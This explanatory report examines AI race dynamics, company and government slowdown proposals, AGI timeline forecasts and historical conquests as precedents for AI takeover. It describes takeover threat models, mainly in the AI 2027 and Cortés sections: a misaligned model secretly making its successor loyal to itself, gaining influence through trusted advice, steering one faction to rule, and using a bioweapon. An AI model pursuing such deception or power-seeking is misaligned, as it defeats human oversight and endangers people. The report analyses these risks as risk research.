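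But the commitment may not have to be perfect. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The rival's overall risk of being destroyed this way is 12.5%. If restraint lowered the chance of the United States using its advantage this way to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 5%, which might be enough to deter the rival from war. Patell and Guest think restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty.

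Katzke and Futerman argue that states should agree not to race. They think each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected others to. If so, inspections that proved nobody was racing would be enough to keep the agreement in place. They expect an ASI project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems doubtful if a company can use the same chips to serve customers and automate AI research on the same day.

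### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

AI companies have also set limits for themselves. Anthropic has one threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one for AI that can cause "dramatic acceleration". An earlier version of its policy defined this acceleration as two years of progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. It measured progress by growth in effective training compute, which combines more computing with better software.

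Whether Anthropic has crossed the higher threshold is disputable. Cotra concludes that it has, because METR estimates that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled. But METR measured test scores and used a later period for comparison. One estimate based on METR's figures suggests that AI alone has made progress only about 1.7 times as fast, slightly short of a doubling.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also provides for published risk reports, with some details removed, and sets a goal of having outside experts review them. The threshold could lead Anthropic to put more effort into safety and could warn outsiders that progress is accelerating. But crossing it wouldn't force Anthropic to stop, and the threshold doesn't limit the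 acceleration or affect other companies.

### The call to slow down and the lawsuit

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests and a legal power to block dangerous AI systems. Also in June, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a slowdown might help the world, provided that Anthropic's global peers agreed to it and it could be enforced.

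On September 12, Amodei went further and called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, CBS News reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the US government.

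The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, along with Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to compete less, and that customers would get less for their money. Their evidence includes a July statement in which senior staff at several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

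The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The suit could therefore deter companies from slowing down together without preventing the government from requiring a slowdown. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable such talks.

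A company that slows down alone can't gain much time. If it is six months ahead and halves its pace, a rival that continues at full speed will catch up in a year. By then, the first company will have made six months of progress instead of twelve.

A joint slowdown by the four companies could last longer and would give safety researchers more time. But developers in China and elsewhere could keep going, and without inspections each of the four would have to trust the others. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that even governments could agree to a voluntary halt, because the capabilities most likely to trigger one, such as hacking, are the ones their armies want. A slowdown would also not stop companies from handing more work to the AI they already have.

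### Reporting and limits

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies before deciding how to control it. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software is improving, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Outside inspectors could test models before the companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

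Better information wouldn't slow AI down by itself, but it would make it easier to notice an acceleration and check compliance with an agreement. It could also reduce the risk of two sides going to war because they misjudge each other's strength. Delaney warns that it could instead raise that risk if a state learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period, similar to Goldstein's cap. Governments could require companies to meet safety conditions before expanding automated research, and prepare ways to pause that research in specific data centres without shutting down everything else. Such a pause could stop an intelligence explosion that depended on those data centres. It would be less effective if the research could move to another country, or if someone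 had already stolen the model.

A government could misuse these powers to hold back every company except one it favoured. That might keep power from passing to AI but concentrate it among a few people. The powers would come too late if governments created them only after an explosion had begun, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

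## What forecasts and historical precedents say about the pace

Governments that want to prepare need some idea of how long they have. Most forecasters predict when AI will reach a particular capability, such as doing all of a company's coding, but not when, or whether, people would then lose control. People could give up control before AI reaches that capability or keep it for decades afterwards.

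### AI 2027

The best-known forecast that covers both capability and control is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published it in April 2025. It has two endings. In the one the authors thought more likely, the United States and China keep racing:

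| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI |
| Early 2027 | AI automates coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| Late 2027 | A misaligned model secretly makes its successor loyal to itself, and people can no longer regain control |
| December 2027 | AI becomes superintelligent |
| 2028–2029 | Robots build factories that make more robots |
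| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon |

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which people lose control of AI about two years before they can see that they have. The misaligned model never escapes from OpenBrain, the fictional company that develops it. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says leading companies control most of the chips, so a system that escaped would fall behind those still inside. A system that stays can gain influence as the company, and then the government, comes to rely on its advice. The model waits until 2030 to kill people because it wants to be sure it can survive without them. Lifland says he and his co-authors didn't feel strongly about how long that would take, and he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%.

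In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work. The authors tried to write a version in which people had much longer to solve the problem, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. Only a small group of people keeps control in this ending. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* puts the number who would hold power by default in the double digits, all of them technology leaders or members of the US executive branch.

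AI 2027 is set in 2027 because that was the most likely single year. Kokotajlo's median, the date with even odds of being too early or too late, was already 2028 at publication. AI 2027 also says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

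### The AI Futures Model

The same group now updates its dates with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then estimates when AI will match top experts at almost everything and when it will become superintelligent, but not when people will lose control.

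In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected. In a later 2026 update, the project brought the dates forward slightly and added two ways of estimating them. The original method extrapolates the length of tasks AI can complete, while the new ones extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers and how much AI companies earn.

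All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the methods aren't fully independent. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

Forecasts from the task-length method depend heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose AI can reliably do four-hour tasks, the automated coder needs to do tasks that take a working year of about 2,000 hours, and the next doubling takes four months. AI then needs nine doublings, which take three years if all are equally long, two years if each is 10% shorter than the one before, and four and a half years if each is 10% longer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this one input can move the automated coder from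 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has 8 inputs instead of 33.

The forecast gives most weight to the method based on programmers' speed. In its simplest form, this method assumes that the extra speed AI provides doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 21 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it would take 15 months. If it doubled every five months but AI currently made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, it would take 44 months. The forecast thus depends heavily on the current speed-up, which is hard to measure because programmers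 misjudge how much AI helps them.

Dates for superintelligence are even less certain. Lifland's median estimate for the time between an automated coder and superintelligence is two years, but he gives a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. According to 80,000 Hours, one reason it could take that long is that, at current growth rates, AI would use a huge share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff by about 2032. If AI hasn't automated its own research by then, progress will probably slow.

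The group's forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. If a government slowed them down, the real dates would be later, but that wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong. Neither 2026 update took account of METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. That finding supports earlier dates, though not necessarily as early as Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year.

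### Company leaders and people who expect a slow transition

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) will arrive before 2028, according to Digg. By this he means roughly AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity.

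The two men know about unreleased models, but they also lead a company that benefits when investors and recruits expect AGI soon. Neither predicts in his forecast that people will lose control when AGI arrives.

Sarma and colleagues report much later dates from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap may reflect the time companies need to adopt AI, but part probably comes from the wording, since rephrasing the same question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. In a survey a year earlier, the two medians were 2060 and 2164.

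| Source of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | People can no longer regain control | Late 2027 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| METR's simpler model | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
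| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Only *AI 2027* gives a date for losing control, and that date comes from a fictional scenario rather than a median forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to take decades, don't think losing control is inevitable. Lee's median estimate of 50 years until AI can survive without people is perhaps the closest thing to a forecast about control from someone who expects a slow transition.

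### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but it scored 94% by September.

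Forecasters have also revised their timelines both later and earlier. During 2025, the forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033, because reasoning models were much better at mathematics and coding than at messier tasks. Then coding agents improved sharply. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that good agents were a decade away, and two months later described them as a powerful alien tool.

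Short trends can also overstate the pace. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast as it did in early 2026, it would equal the world's output in early 2028. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* more cautiously estimated that existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two.

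In April, Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In a later update, they put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

AI 2027 was less accurate about politics. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, but the authors found no sign that this had happened. The scenario also says that OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, could protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then. The authors doubted that real companies were that secure, because the companies' own AI agents could get past their security. The scenario's largest numerical error was in predicting how much attention the public would give AI.

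These misses matter because the second half of the scenario depends on how governments and companies react. The part the authors have checked mostly extrapolates trends in computing and test scores, and they warned in the scenario that everything after 2026 was much less certain. A good record so far is therefore evidence for the predicted date of the automated coder, but little evidence about whether people would lose control within months of its arrival.

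### Why faster capability doesn't settle the date of a power shift

Suppose someone expected AI to match human experts in 2035 and to run most companies and government offices by 2055, because organisations would need 20 years to adapt. If AI matches experts in 2028 and organisations still need 20 years, AI would run most of them by 2048.

The forecast date of the power shift might not move at all if the delay depends on something else, such as how fast builders can put up power stations. It could move much more than seven years earlier if AI shortened the delay, for example by designing better robots. Showing that the forecast of a power shift was too slow therefore requires separate evidence about the delay.

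For a while, that evidence pointed towards a long delay. 80,000 Hours quotes Patel's remark that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics had. The 2026 revenue figures have weakened this argument, because customers who spend billions of dollars on AI tools are probably using them. Forecasters seem to have underestimated adoption as well as capability.

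But revenue doesn't measure how much people let AI decide. None of the dates forecast for people losing control have arrived yet, so nobody has a track record on the question.

### Fast shifts of power in history

History offers some evidence about how quickly an advantage can turn into control. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that small groups have conquered large regions with only a modest advantage. Britain's industrial lead and the American nuclear monopoly were larger advantages in some ways, but they led to slower or more limited control.

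| Case | Advantage | How long control took | Allies, disease or restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés against the Aztec Empire | About 500 men with steel weapons, 13 horses and a few cannons, against an empire of several million | Just over two years, 1519–1521 | 80,000 to 200,000 local allies in the final assault; smallpox from 1520 |
| Francisco Pizarro against the Inca Empire | 168 soldiers with steel weapons, horses and guns | A year to take the capital, 40 years to end resistance (1532–1572) | Local allies; an epidemic and a civil war before Pizarro attacked |
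| Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 soldiers, with better ships | About seven years to take key ports, 1506–1513 | Local allies; no epidemic |
| Britain's industrial lead | About 2% of the world's people and 20% of its manufacturing by 1860 | Decades, and never over other industrial powers | Mostly Indian soldiers in India |
| The American nuclear monopoly | The only nuclear weapons in the world | No global control in four years, 1945–1949 | Restraint, and few bombs |

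Cortés and Pizarro each captured an emperor and gave orders through him. They also recruited people who resented the empire or were fighting over it. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, about one in a hundred of Cortés's soldiers was Spanish. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI could take power without being stronger than everyone else combined. It could advise one human faction, help that faction win, and gradually become the real ruler. *AI 2027* describes a similar path, in which the AI gains power by staying useful to the people who already have it.

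Critics, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease mattered more than Spanish skill. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war. It may eventually have killed well over half the population. Kokotajlo answers that even a 90% loss would have left the Spanish hugely outnumbered, but this assumes that an empire with a tenth of its people has a tenth of its power. The empire may have far less if the people who gave orders, grew food and led armies are dead.

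Kokotajlo's view has some support from the timing in Mexico, where Cortés had captured the emperor and found his main allies before smallpox struck. Kokotajlo first accepted that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three histories. The Portuguese case also shows that disease wasn't always necessary. But Afonso wanted only ports, and he failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

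Kokotajlo may also understate the technological gap. Some military historians think that steel, horses and disciplined infantry gave the Spanish an overwhelming advantage in open battle, and that Portuguese warships were far better than anything else in the Indian Ocean. If so, these cases show that a small force with much better weapons can win, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI only slightly better than its rivals could take over.

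Britain built its industrial lead slowly. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of the world's manufacturing output rose from about 2% in 1750 to 20% in 1860. With that lead, Britain could win wars quickly. Between 1839 and 1842, about 20,000 troops with steam-powered gunboats forced China, which had around 400 million people, to open five ports and give up Hong Kong. But Britain didn't rule China, and it had begun to conquer India in 1757, before it had much of an industrial lead. A century later, Indian soldiers in the East India Company's armies outnumbered Europeans by about five to one.

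Other countries copied British industry, and the United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing by 1900. AI could leave rivals much less time to catch up. In Binder's scenario of an industrial explosion, output grows tenfold in just over three years.

**The American nuclear monopoly** lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. In that time, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. American leaders didn't use nuclear weapons to stop either. In 1946 they proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms.

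Besides restraint, a shortage of bombs kept the United States from turning its nuclear monopoly into a decisive strategic advantage. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, probably too few to keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. A company could copy an AI model much faster than the United States could make plutonium, so scarcity might protect AI's opponents for less time. A misaligned AI might also show no restraint.

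American leaders didn't know how long their nuclear lead would last. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet test came less than two months later, partly because spies had passed on American designs. A country that leads in AI could misjudge its lead in the same way.

### What these cases can't show

People remember dramatic conquests better than failed ones. If 100 small forces had attacked large states and five had won, a list of famous victories would include only those five, so it couldn't be used to estimate the odds of winning. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests by people from the same small region within a few decades are unlikely to be luck. Before he had heard of Afonso, he had also expected to find a third case.

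That is a reasonable reply to the claim that the conquests were flukes, but it doesn't give a success rate, and some attempts failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, later landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Maya had no single emperor whose capture would have given the Spanish the whole region, which suggests that centralised states may be easier to take over quickly. A government that made most of its decisions through one AI system might have a similar weakness.

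The Spanish also had some advantages that AI lacks. The Aztecs and Incas had never seen such people or weapons, while developers build AI systems and can test them for months. The Spanish could also live off the land they invaded, whereas AI needs chips and electricity that people still supply. But Cortés had to wait for ships to bring reinforcements, while an AI system with access to enough chips could copy itself within hours.
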